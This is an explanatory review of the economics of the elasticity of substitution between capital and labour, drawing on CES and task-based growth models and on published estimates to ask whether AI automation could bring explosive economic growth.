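# The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, and whether it rules out explosive growth from AI

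## What does an elasticity of substitution below one mean, and why does it matter for growth?

Economists divide the inputs to production into capital (machines, buildings, software and other equipment) and labour (the hours people work). The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) measures how readily firms replace one with the other. It is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of capital to labour when the relative price of the two changes by one per cent. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machinery, and firms respond by using about 5 per cent more machinery per worker, σ is about 0.5.

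The elasticity has become important in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). World output grows by about 3 per cent a year, and some researchers think AI could make it grow ten times as fast. AI runs on capital, so whether they are right depends largely on how much more an economy can produce when its capital grows and its workforce does not.

Chirinko (2008), in *σ*, credits John Hicks and Joan Robinson with independently arriving at the elasticity of substitution in the early 1930s, Hicks while studying wages and the division of national income. Chirinko traces the link between the elasticity and the possibility of perpetual growth to a 1956 paper by Robert Solow.

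### The formula

Most of the argument uses the CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", which Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow introduced in 1961:

Y = A[aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the general level of productivity, and a is a weight on capital between zero and one. The exponent ρ, called the substitution parameter, is negative when σ is below one and positive when σ is above one. At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula would require dividing by zero, but as σ approaches one the formula approaches the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = AK^a L^(1−a).

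The sign of ρ determines what happens as capital grows and labour stays fixed. With ρ = −1, for instance, K^ρ is 1/K, which shrinks as K grows. Capital's term approaches zero, labour's term stays the same, and output rises towards A(1 − a)^(1/ρ)L, a ceiling proportional to the amount of labour. If ρ is positive, K^ρ and output both grow without limit, and there would be some output even with no workers.

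Inputs are gross complements when the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, and gross substitutes when it is above one. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theoretical literature, illustrates an elasticity of zero with left and right shoes, where surplus left shoes are useless. With an infinite elasticity, buyers use only the cheaper input.

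### Ten times the capital

In an economy with a = 1/3 and K = L = Y = 1 (so A is also 1), capital initially earns a third of all income, whatever the value of σ. Comparing elasticities requires a common baseline like this. Suppose we multiply capital by ten, and then by a hundred, while holding labour fixed.

| σ | ρ | Output, capital × 10 | Capital share, capital × 10 | Output, capital × 100 | Capital share, capital × 100 |
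|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.43 | 5% | 1.49 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.15 | 33% | 4.64 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.96 | 61% | 16.0 | 83% |

When σ = 0.5 and capital rises from 1 unit to 10 with labour fixed, capital's term is 1/3 × 1/10, or 0.033, and labour's is 0.667. Output is one divided by their sum, 0.7, which gives 1.43. Adding more capital shrinks its term towards zero, so output cannot exceed one divided by 0.667, or 1.5. The first nine extra units of capital add 0.43 to output, and the next ninety add about 0.06.

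*Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) illustrates the intuition with a thought experiment about laptops. Giving a billion good laptops to the workers who would gain most from them would raise world output. A second billion would still help somewhat. Once there were ten billion, another billion would make little difference, because there would not be enough people to use them.

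Income shares follow from prices. In a competitive market, each input earns what its last unit adds to output. When σ is 0.5, the relative price of capital must fall by about 2 per cent for firms to use 1 per cent more of it, so a tenfold increase in capital cuts its relative price a hundredfold. Owners have ten times as many machines, each earning a hundredth as much relative to a worker, so their total income drops from half of what workers earn to a twentieth. Wages roughly double. At σ = 2, the relative price of capital falls only by a factor of about 3.2, so owners' total income rises substantially relative to workers'. At σ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, the fall in price exactly offsets the rise in quantity, so the shares stay constant.

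Computers may be a real example. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report that the share of American private business income going to information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Computing power has grown enormously over the same years, but its price has fallen even faster, as one would expect of an input that complements the rest of production. The rise before 2000 fits this explanation less well, since computing power was growing then too.

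The ceiling on output depends on how far below one the elasticity lies. In the same economy, the ceiling is 1.2 times the starting level at σ = 0.3, about 5 times at σ = 0.8, and 38 times at σ = 0.9. A value just under one therefore rules out unlimited growth from capital alone but still allows a very large increase in output. The formula assumes that σ stays the same however far the economy moves from its starting point. Trammell and Korinek treat this assumption as a convenience. The true elasticity may depend on how scarce labour is, and it may change over time.

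When σ is above one, the extra output from each new machine still declines, but it never falls below a fixed positive amount. At σ = 2 in this example, another unit of capital always adds at least a ninth of a unit of output a year, however much capital there is. People can save part of that output, build more machines with it, and repeat the process indefinitely, but the resulting growth need not be fast. An economy that saves a quarter of its output would settle towards growth of about 2.8 per cent a year if machines never wore out. With depreciation of 5 per cent a year, it would not keep growing at all. A σ above one removes the ceiling on output, but whether output keeps growing, and how fast, depends on saving, depreciation and the productivity of the machines.

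### Why labour is the input that runs short

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because people can reinvest output to increase its stock. For most of history human labour was accumulable too, since more food meant more surviving children, who grew up to produce more food and more ideas. Davidson argues that this loop helps to explain why world growth sped up over the last ten thousand years. The loop broke down from about 1880 in the richer countries, where families had fewer children as they grew wealthier. A modern economy can turn extra output into more machines within a year or two, but extra output no longer leads to more workers.

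Rich economies have nonetheless kept growing. They can do so with σ below one, but only if technology makes each hour of work more productive, which has the same effect in the formula as a larger L. In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek put the pace of this labour-augmenting progress at roughly 2 per cent a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. Machines then accumulate in step with effective labour, and output per person rises at the same 2 per cent. The ceiling therefore rises no faster than technology raises workers' productivity.

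If AI only made existing kinds of capital ten times as productive, the effect on output would be the same as having ten times as much capital. At σ = 0.5, output would rise by a one-off 43 per cent, and workers would end up with about 95 per cent of all income. But Trammell and Korinek, following Acemoglu and Restrepo, point out that the labour share has been falling in recent decades, especially in the industries that automated most. So automation evidently changes which jobs machines do, as well as making machines more plentiful.

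### From sectors to tasks: the Baumol effect

The same logic of scarcity applies to activities as well as inputs. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour rises steadily, and a sector where it hardly rises at all. His example from the second sector was a half-hour horn quintet, which takes five players a total of two and a half hours of labour and which audiences don't want played faster. Wages in the two sectors must stay roughly in line, or the musicians would leave. As productivity pushes up manufacturing wages, the cost of a concert therefore rises without limit, while the cost of a manufactured good such as an air conditioner stays flat.

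The outcome depends on demand. If audiences buy fewer tickets as prices rise, concerts dwindle with little effect on the rest of the economy. If people insist on the same proportion of concerts to air conditioners, workers must keep moving into the stagnant sector, and Baumol showed that overall growth then falls towards zero. Suppose productivity in the progressive sector grows by 2 per cent a year and each sector starts with half the workforce. By his formula, total output grows by 1 per cent a year at first, about 0.5 per cent after fifty years and about 0.2 per cent after a century, when 88 per cent of workers are in the stagnant sector. The Baumol effect is this tendency of essential but slowly improving activities to take a growing share of spending and hold back growth. It results from complementarity, as did the ceiling on output in the tenfold example.

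In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply Baumol's idea to the individual tasks that make up production. They argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve", and they call such tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives a small example from research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

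Dividing production into tasks introduces another elasticity, σ_task, which is easy to confuse with σ. It measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. On a farm it is low, because extra ploughing does not make up for a missed harvest. Yet machines can still replace people within a task, as when a combine harvester replaces workers who threshed by hand. When wages rise, a farmer may be able to hand a task over to a machine, which raises the ratio of capital to labour. That change counts towards σ but does not affect σ_task.

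Jones and Tonetti conclude that σ is an upper bound on σ_task, and that the two would be equal only if no task ever passed from workers to machines. Some authors nevertheless use estimates of one in place of the other. For example, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put published estimates of σ into a model that requires σ_task. If Jones and Tonetti are right, this substitution understates how much the weak links constrain growth.

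### What counts as explosive growth

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of world output above 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, the world economy would double in under three years, compared with 20 to 30 years at today's 3 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu refine this definition by requiring output to exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rapid recovery from a disaster does not qualify.

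The 30 per cent threshold concerns only the speed of growth, so an economy growing at a constant 35 per cent would pass it without accelerating. Much of the theoretical literature is about acceleration, and Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite on any given date. This happens in their model if machines take over every task in producing goods while technology keeps improving. Output then becomes proportional to capital, and each improvement makes capital grow faster. Such an economy might still take a long time to reach 30 per cent growth.

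In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date. An economy that starts at 3 per cent growth, and whose growth rate doubles each time its size doubles, would be ten times as large after thirty years and growing at 30 per cent a year. Its output would become infinite a little over three years later. Aghion and colleagues derive this kind of path from the full automation of research, where new ideas speed up the discovery of further ideas. No real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so a Type II result is best taken to mean that growth becomes very fast before something outside the equation stops it.

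Most estimates put σ below one. Some people infer from this that the limited supply of human labour will soon constrain the gains from more and better machines, so AI will not bring explosive growth. Critics reply that the estimates come from machines that needed people to work with them, whereas AI able to do human work would add to the supply of labour.

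## What values have economists found, and how far can they be trusted?

Economists have been estimating σ since the CES formula appeared in 1961, and their results vary widely. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 published estimates from 121 studies. About three-quarters of them lie between zero and one, 21 per cent exceed one, and 4 per cent are negative, which makes no economic sense. Much of the disagreement arises because technology changes at the same time as prices do, and firms take years to adjust to either.

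### Prices and technology move together

Firms use more machinery per worker when wages rise relative to the cost of capital. They may also do so when new technology changes how much each input contributes, even if prices stay the same. Economists call this biased technical change. In a CES economy, the two influences add up as follows:

growth of K/L = σ × growth of w/r + (1 − σ) × growth of A_L/A_K

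Here w is the wage, r is the cost of using a unit of capital for a year, and A_L and A_K are the efficiency of labour and of capital. National accounts contain the growth of K/L and of w/r, but nobody observes efficiency directly, so the equation has two unknowns: the elasticity and the growth of relative efficiency.

In the American private sector, capital per unit of labour grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1987 to 2021, while wages grew by 0.9 per cent a year relative to the cost of capital (Alwyn Young, *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, 2025). If technical change had no bias, σ would have to be about 1.9. But σ = 0.5 fits equally well if labour's efficiency grew about 2.5 percentage points a year faster than capital's. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data of this kind alone cannot determine σ. Every estimate therefore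 needs either an assumption about technology or a change in prices unrelated to technology.

If σ is 0.5, the efficiency of American capital must have fallen by nearly 1 per cent a year. Young calculates that the efficiency of both capital and labour can have risen only if σ is above 1.38. Machines are unlikely to have got worse, so he explains the fall by automation, as Aghion and colleagues had also suggested. As capital takes over more tasks, a given stock is spread over more of them, and each unit appears less productive. A low σ is therefore plausible even if machines have not got worse. But it leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by machines replacing workers, because the effect of newly invented ways to automate is counted in the technology term.

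Young's own estimates use data from 61 American industries. To separate σ from technology, he assumes that unexpected changes in the efficiency of capital, of labour and of purchased materials are unrelated to one another. The two versions of his model that fit best give σ = 0.425 and 0.469. When he forces σ above one in otherwise similar versions, he gets about 1.5, but the model fits less well. He calls his assumption "heroic", and says that believing the precise figures requires "restrictive articles of faith".

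### Short-run data for a long-run number

The elasticity that matters for growth describes how firms respond to a price change once they have fully adjusted, but the available data mostly record what firms do from one year to the next. A company does not redesign its factory because interest rates dipped for six months, so annual data make capital look less responsive than it is. Estimates are also low because firms push interest rates up when many of them want to invest at once, so heavy investment coincides with expensive capital. In Chirinko's review, older estimates of the elasticity from aggregate investment data range from zero to 0.30.

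To get around this problem, Chirinko, Fazzari and Meyer split the period covered by a panel of American firms in half and averaged each firm's figures within each half. They then compared the change in a firm's capital per unit of output with the change in its cost of capital, and found σ = 0.40. Two other long-run methods, applied to the same firms, gave 0.52 and 0.54, so the choice of method can change the estimate by up to 0.14 even when the data are identical. After weighing several dozen such estimates, Chirinko settled on a range of 0.40 to 0.60.

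Chirinko and Mallick (2017), in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, took the idea further by passing data on American industries through a low-pass filter, which keeps slow movements in a series and removes fast ones. They found that standard methods, which leave the fast movements in, produce estimates of σ that are 40 to 70 per cent too low. Their preferred estimate, which corrects for this, is again 0.40, still far below one.

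### Building up from factories

*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) estimates σ for American manufacturing from differences in wages between places. Its main source is a census of more than 180,000 factories, taken every five years. Local wage differences last for decades, so factories have had time to adapt to them, while the cost of capital is roughly the same across the country.

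They first measure substitution inside a factory, by comparing factories in the same industry across local labour markets to see how spending on capital relative to labour varies with the local wage. If σ is 0.4, a factory in a place with 10 per cent higher wages will use about 4 per cent more capital per worker, and its spending on capital relative to labour will be about 6 per cent lower. Across census years, the estimates of σ lie roughly between 0.3 and 0.5.

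High wages might result from unusual local technology, which would bring back the original problem. Oberfield and Raval therefore repeat the exercise using only the part of the wage difference they can trace to outside causes, such as climate, since people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant. The results hardly change.

The second step is to account for shifts between factories. Suppose one furniture maker relies mostly on machines and another mostly on hand work. When wages rise, the hand-made furniture goes up in price by more, and some customers switch. The industry now uses more capital per worker even if neither firm has changed its methods. Oberfield and Raval combine the two effects in a weighted average:

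σ for the industry = (1 − χ) × σ within factories + χ × ε

ε measures how strongly business moves towards factories whose costs have risen less. The weight χ measures how much factories differ in their reliance on capital. It would be zero if they all relied on capital equally, and one if some used only machines and the rest only people. In 1987, σ within factories averaged about 0.43, χ about 0.1 and ε about 2.9, which gives (0.9 × 0.43) + (0.1 × 2.9), or about 0.68. Including shifts between industries raises the figure for all manufacturing to 0.72. By 2007 that figure had fallen to 0.54.

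This is probably the most convincing estimate, because it does not depend on guessing how technology changed over time. But allowing for factories that open and close gives a range of about 0.35 to 0.65. Higher wages may also lead inventors to develop different machines, and Oberfield and Raval show that in their model this moves the long-run elasticity towards one, though never past it. The estimate also covers only manufacturing in one rich country. In a 2014 version of the paper, Oberfield and Raval found a substantially higher elasticity in less-developed countries.

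### Pooling the published estimates

Two teams have tried to derive an overall estimate from the published studies. One of them, Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, analysed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies of the United States. They attribute most of the variation between estimates to how each study models technological change, and put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87.

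Values within that range imply very different limits on output. In the example economy of the previous section, adding capital while labour stays fixed could raise output to at most 1.4 times its starting level if σ is 0.45, but up to 15 times if σ is 0.87. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets ρ to −0.65 (a σ of about 0.6), near the middle of the range.

Gechert and colleagues asked whether economists report their results selectively. The raw average of the estimates they collected, with each study weighted equally, is 0.9, close enough to one to make Cobb–Douglas look reasonable. But suppose the true value is 0.5 and a study's data are noisy, so that it is as likely to produce −0.3 as 1.3. A researcher who gets −0.3 knows something has gone wrong, because the elasticity can't be negative, and tries another specification, while one who gets 1.3 sees no obvious problem and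 publishes. This makes the published average too high, and the bias is largest in the noisiest studies.

Gechert and colleagues use this pattern to correct for selective reporting. They found that estimates rise with their standard error, the usual measure of imprecision, roughly along the line 0.49 + 0.88 × standard error. Estimates with a standard error of 0.5 therefore average about 0.93. Without selective reporting, imprecise estimates would scatter more widely than precise ones but have the same average. The line gives 0.49 for a perfectly precise estimate, and they take this as the corrected mean. Four methods that do not assume a straight line give between 0.43 and 0.55.

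They get from 0.5 to their headline figure of 0.3 by giving more weight to the methods they consider best. Most of the reduction comes from favouring comparisons between industries over comparisons between countries, and from favouring studies that estimate the elasticity from how capital responds to its own cost. Those estimates average 0.4, while estimates based on how labour responds to wages average about twice as much. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the final figure extends up to 0.6.

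The 0.5 is easier to defend than the 0.3. Several independent techniques give 0.5, whereas the step down to 0.3 depends on a judgement about method that the team itself describes as subjective. Estimates based on the cost of capital are also the most exposed to the short-run problem, which pulls them down, and a correction for selective reporting cannot remove an error that careful and precise studies share.

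### The case for a value above one

The main challenge to these figures comes from research on why workers' share of income has fallen. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, Neiman and Karabarbounis (2014) documented a fall since the early 1980s in most countries and industries. They argue that firms replaced workers as machinery and other investment goods became cheaper, and that this explains about half of the decline. Their explanation requires σ to be above one, because if it were below one, cheaper capital would have raised the labour share. They estimated σ at 1.25 by comparing countries where the price of capital followed different paths.

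The comparison is subject to the identification problem. If the countries where equipment became cheap were also the ones that found new ways to automate, the estimated effect of the price includes the effect of the new technology. Glover and Short (2019) used the same data on investment prices and labour shares with a different method, and obtained a σ near or below one. Oberfield and Raval offer another explanation for the fall in labour's share of American manufacturing, from about 73 per cent in 1970 to 55 per cent in 2011. Because their σ is lower, they attribute the fall to biased technical change rather than faster accumulation of capital.

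Thomas Piketty, in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, put σ between 1.3 and 1.6. He observed that capital had grown relative to income while its share of income rose, which would again require an elasticity above one if technology had no bias. Matthew Rognlie pointed out that Piketty's figure is not comparable with most others, because Piketty measures income after subtracting the wear and tear on capital. Most econometric estimates use gross output, before that subtraction. The two elasticities are related by

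net σ = gross σ × (capital's share of net income ÷ capital's share of gross income)

Suppose output is 100, capital earns 33, and depreciation is 15. Net of depreciation, capital's share is 18 out of 85, or 21 per cent, and the net elasticity is about 0.64 times the gross one. Piketty's range would correspond to a gross σ of roughly 2.0 to 2.5, well above most estimates.

Some economists take a milder dissenting view, that σ is close enough to one for Cobb–Douglas to be adequate. Ernst Berndt (1976) found a value of about one for the United States, assuming that technical change had no bias. That assumption largely determines the result, because if income shares are steady while wages rise, and biased technical change is ruled out, σ must be one. Later researchers who allowed for bias mostly found values between 0.5 and 0.9. Results are less uniform for individual industries. Andrew Young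 (2013), in *U.S. Elasticities of Substitution and Factor Augmentation at the Industry Level*, studied 35 industries from 1960 to 2005 and concluded that σ is probably below one in a large majority of them, which leaves some where Cobb–Douglas may be adequate. He estimated that the aggregate σ was below 0.62.

The table lists the main estimates. Its last column shows the highest output that extra capital could produce in the example economy, as a multiple of starting output.

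| Study | Evidence | σ | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chirinko | Review of earlier studies | 0.40–0.60 | 1.3–1.8 |
| Chirinko and Mallick | US industries, slow movements only | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| Oberfield and Raval | US factories, local wages | 0.5–0.7 | 1.5–2.6 |
| Knoblach and colleagues | 77 studies of the US | 0.45–0.87 | 1.4–15 |
| Gechert and colleagues | 121 studies, many countries | 0.3 (0.5 before method choices) | 1.2 (1.5) |
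| Alwyn Young | 61 US industries, 1987–2021 | 0.43–0.47 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Neiman and Karabarbounis | Capital prices across countries | 1.25 | None |
| Piketty | Long-run capital and income shares | 1.3–1.6 (net) | None |

### Computers, software and skill

All these figures are for capital as a whole, which includes things as different as office blocks, lorries and software. The few estimates for particular kinds of capital suggest that the elasticity varies widely between them. Chirinko lists an American study from 2003 with an elasticity of 0.18 for total investment and 1.59 for computers, and a British one from the same year with corresponding figures of 0.32 and 1.33.

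These numbers measure how strongly firms' purchases of computers respond to their price, but a firm that buys more computers may be replacing filing cabinets or older equipment, not workers. The numbers also fit poorly with the fall in information technology's share of income since the dot-com boom.

More recent work compares computing capital with labour directly. *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* (Jerbashian, 2026) separates traditional capital from a bundle of information technology and intellectual property, which includes software and research. In the 2024 working paper, which covers nine European countries from 1996 to 2020, the bundle is a gross substitute for labour, while traditional capital is a gross complement. This is the most direct evidence that σ could rise as economies invest more in software and less in buildings and vehicles.

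However, Jerbashian uses EU KLEMS, a database of European growth accounts. Alwyn Young examined one release of that database and rejected it for his own work. In 1,306 of 4,929 cases, the recorded growth of total tangible capital was either lower or higher than the growth of both its components, which is arithmetically impossible. Separately, Oberfield and Raval found that the elasticity for American manufacturing fell while computers were spreading through factories.

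The elasticity also differs between groups of workers. Krusell and colleagues (2000), cited in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), found that new equipment complements educated workers and often replaces less-educated ones. They estimated an elasticity of about 1.67 between equipment and less-educated labour, and about 0.67 between equipment and educated labour. An aggregate σ of 0.5 is therefore compatible with machines easily replacing some workers. *AI and jobs* concludes that the aggregate figure is of little use for understanding AI in particular, because it lumps together too many kinds of capital.

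Knoblach and Stöckl (2019), in *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?*, argue on theoretical grounds that the σ economists measure is not a fixed property of technology. It also reflects what consumers buy, which industries are growing, and institutions that affect how freely firms can change their methods.

### How far the data reach

The estimates come from fairly small changes. In Young's American data, capital per unit of labour rose by roughly 80 per cent over 34 years, and wages relative to the cost of capital rose by roughly 35 per cent. Within that range, the evidence for a σ below one is good because it comes from firms, factories and industries, and from methods whose errors run in different directions. But the argument about explosive growth concerns tenfold or hundredfold increases in capital with a constant workforce. There are no data from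 any economy on such a change, and nearly all the machines in the existing data needed people to operate, maintain or direct them.

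## How does a low elasticity limit growth while some tasks still need people?

Extra machines add little to output when there are too few people to work with them, but machines that take over some of those people's tasks can add a lot. Aghion and colleagues separate the two effects by modelling production as a long list of tasks, each done by either people or machines.

### The task model

The model combines tasks using the CES formula, with the exponent now equal to (σ_task − 1)/σ_task. Aghion and colleagues assume that ρ is negative, so tasks are gross complements. One unit of labour produces one unit of any task. Once engineers have automated a task, one unit of capital produces the same amount. Let f be the unautomated share, the fraction of tasks that still need human labour. If firms spread their machines evenly over the automated tasks and their workers evenly over the others, output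 is

Y = A[(1 − f)^(1−ρ) K^ρ + f^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Automation changes the weights on capital and labour. When f falls from 0.5 to 0.25, for example, each remaining task gets twice as many workers. The formula also determines how capital and labour divide income:

capital share ÷ labour share = ((1 − f)/f)^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

Aghion and colleagues describe a race between automation and the accumulation of machines. Automation raises capital's share of income by giving machines more tasks. Accumulation lowers it, because the price of what machines produce falls faster than its quantity grows. Suppose σ_task is 0.5, machines do half the tasks, and there are two units of capital per worker. Capital then earns a third of income. Doubling the number of machines cuts that share to a fifth, and machines would have to take over another 9 per cent of all tasks to bring it back to a third.

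In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate and capital's share of income levels off at about a third, even though the fraction of tasks that people do approaches zero. So workers can still earn most of the income after a long history of automation.

The race also means that automation need not raise capital's share in any particular industry. Aghion and colleagues compared American industries from 2004 to 2014 and found little correlation between the number of robots adopted and the change in capital's share. This is consistent with the model but only loosely supports it, because unions and market power also affect income shares.

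### Why every task matters when the elasticity is below one

If f stays fixed while firms keep adding machines, capital's term in the output formula shrinks towards zero, and output approaches a ceiling:

Y = A × L × f^(−1/(1 − σ_task))

The ceiling is finite for any f above zero. With σ_task at 0.5 and people doing only 1 per cent of tasks, it is 10,000 times what the same workers could produce without machines. Growth would end there unless technology improved or f fell further. At f = 0, labour's term disappears and output becomes A × K, so the economy can make more of every input it needs. Aghion and colleagues therefore conclude that, when σ_task is below one, growth explodes only if machines take over all tasks. Jones and Tonetti add that growth can also explode if f keeps shrinking towards zero fast enough, without reaching it.

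Under Cobb–Douglas, automating a large enough fraction of tasks would make growth explode. More capital raises output directly and also speeds up research, which raises output again. Growth accelerates if 1 per cent more capital raises output by more than 1 per cent through the two channels together. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues which implies that 1 per cent more research input eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 per cent. On that figure, growth would explode once machines did about 76 per cent of the tasks in both production and research, because 1 per cent more capital would add 0.76 per cent to output directly and 0.24 per cent through research.

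*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2025) uses a Cobb–Douglas model in which automating 13 per cent of tasks is enough for explosive growth. That is far below the 76 per cent in this simple calculation, which implies that research feeds back on itself much more strongly in the paper's model. If σ_task is below one and the set of human tasks is fixed, there is no such threshold, however strong the feedback.

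Much therefore depends on ρ being negative, yet Aghion and colleagues quote no estimate of the elasticity to support it. Their section on evidence cites Neiman and Karabarbounis, whose estimate of σ was 1.25, only for the rise in capital's share. Their main argument is that if the elasticity were above one in research, ordinary capital accumulation would make growth explode under fairly general conditions, even without automation. Since growth has not exploded, they treat an elasticity below one as the natural case to study. This is a reasonable argument against values above one, but it does not exclude Cobb–Douglas or distinguish 0.3 from 0.9.

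### From the model to numbers

Jones and Tonetti have no direct estimate of σ_task, so they rely on estimates of σ, which is its upper bound. Their baseline of 0.3 is below most of the estimates they cite and equal to the headline figure of Gechert and colleagues. Because σ sets no lower limit on σ_task, 0.3 is a choice within a range.

They also point to information technology, whose share of income has fallen since 2000. If σ_task were one or higher, the spread of computers to new tasks could only have raised that share. The fall is therefore good evidence that σ_task is below one, at least for the tasks computers do, but it does not show how far below.

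Even a high elasticity for the economy as a whole would not show whether there is a bottleneck. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a response to an argument that AI able to do remote work could greatly raise output, makes this point about the elasticity between remote and non-remote work.

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 per cent of people's remaining tasks each year, and improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

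If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 per cent of its later growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain. That loss equals around half of all economic growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti.

They call the measurement "heroic", and the result depends heavily on it. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

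Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. In their model, part of output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. The figures here come from version 0.4 of their paper, dated March 2026.

In the first simulation, automation follows past patterns. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than under constant growth. The results for the first 75 years are almost the same whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3 per cent of tasks for ever.

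In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The simulation results have changed between versions. In Jones and Tonetti's January draft, the gain by 2060 on past patterns was 19 per cent. In slides Jones showed in May, simulated growth reaches 13 per cent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique published in July, gives the same figure, dates it to 2040, and reports a task elasticity of 0.2. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from an essay by Jones. Of the two simulations, only the January one supports that conclusion.

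How much does the choice of 0.3 matter? Jones and Tonetti give an approximate test for whether growth eventually explodes when the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero. It does if the following number is above one:

(0.5 + x/(1 − σ_task)) ÷ 3

Here x is the percentage of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is the assumed annual improvement in people's own productivity, and 3 is the growth rate of total output. Past patterns give a value just under one, and the computer industry gives about two. With σ_task at 0.5 and everything else unchanged, past patterns would give 1.3, so growth would eventually explode in that case too. But the explosion would be more than 150 years away, according to a simplified equation in the same paper. A different elasticity can therefore change whether growth eventually explodes without changing much in this century.

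### A boom without full automation

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth could be explosive for a time even if some tasks always need people. If AI automated a large share of tasks within a few years, output would have to rise a lot before it reached its new limit. In an economy that starts with people doing every task, output would grow in total by a factor of f^(−1/(1 − σ_task)), where f is the share of tasks that still need people and σ_task is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This assumes that the automated tasks become unlimited and the displaced workers move to the remaining ones.

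When people keep a tenth of the tasks (f = 0.1), output rises 100-fold at σ_task = 0.5 and about 27-fold at 0.3. It rises at least tenfold (1/f) however low σ_task is, because ten times as many people now work on each remaining task. Erdil and Besiroglu apply the range that Knoblach and colleagues estimated for σ, 0.45 to 0.87, to tasks. At f = 0.1, this gives increases from 66-fold to about 49 million-fold. The highest figure is not a useful forecast, and the lower ones are a better guide because σ is an upper bound on σ_task.

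Jones, by contrast, says that infinite software would make the United States only about 2 per cent richer. His calculation uses the same kind of production function, but f is 0.98 instead of 0.1 because software accounts for about 2 per cent of the economy. He also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so nobody moves to them from software. The table separates the effects of these two differences, showing output as a multiple of its starting level when the automated tasks become unlimited.

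| Unautomated share (f) | σ_task | Workers stay where they are | Workers move to remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 0.98 | 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |

For software, letting workers move adds only about two percentage points, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from f. Moving matters much more when machines take over most tasks, and accounts for a factor of ten at f = 0.1.

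### Workers, machines and time

Jones and Tonetti also consider the automation of all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. They assume this work earns half of labour's income, equal to a third of GDP. At σ_task = 0.3, an unlimited supply of it raises output by less than a fifth.

That result again assumes that the displaced workers produce nothing elsewhere. If they all moved to physical work and were as productive there as the people already doing it, the same model would give an increase of about 48 per cent. If the tasks that machines already do also became unlimited, output would be 3.2 times as high. The actual effect probably lies between these figures, at least for the first decade. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused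 night. An accountant could learn either job, but it would take time, and not every accountant would be good at it.

Output can get close to its ceiling with a finite supply of automated work, although this still requires a great deal of equipment. In the example with f = 0.1 and σ_task = 0.3, output gets within 10 per cent of the 27-fold ceiling once machines can do about forty times as much work as the entire original workforce. If machines can do only about thirteen times as much, output rises about 13-fold.

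Whether growth is explosive depends most on the assumed speed of the increase. A 27-fold increase over ten years is explosive growth of about 39 per cent a year, but spread over thirty years it is 12 per cent a year, which is not explosive. Even the 100-fold increase at σ_task = 0.5 comes to only about 17 per cent a year if it takes thirty years.

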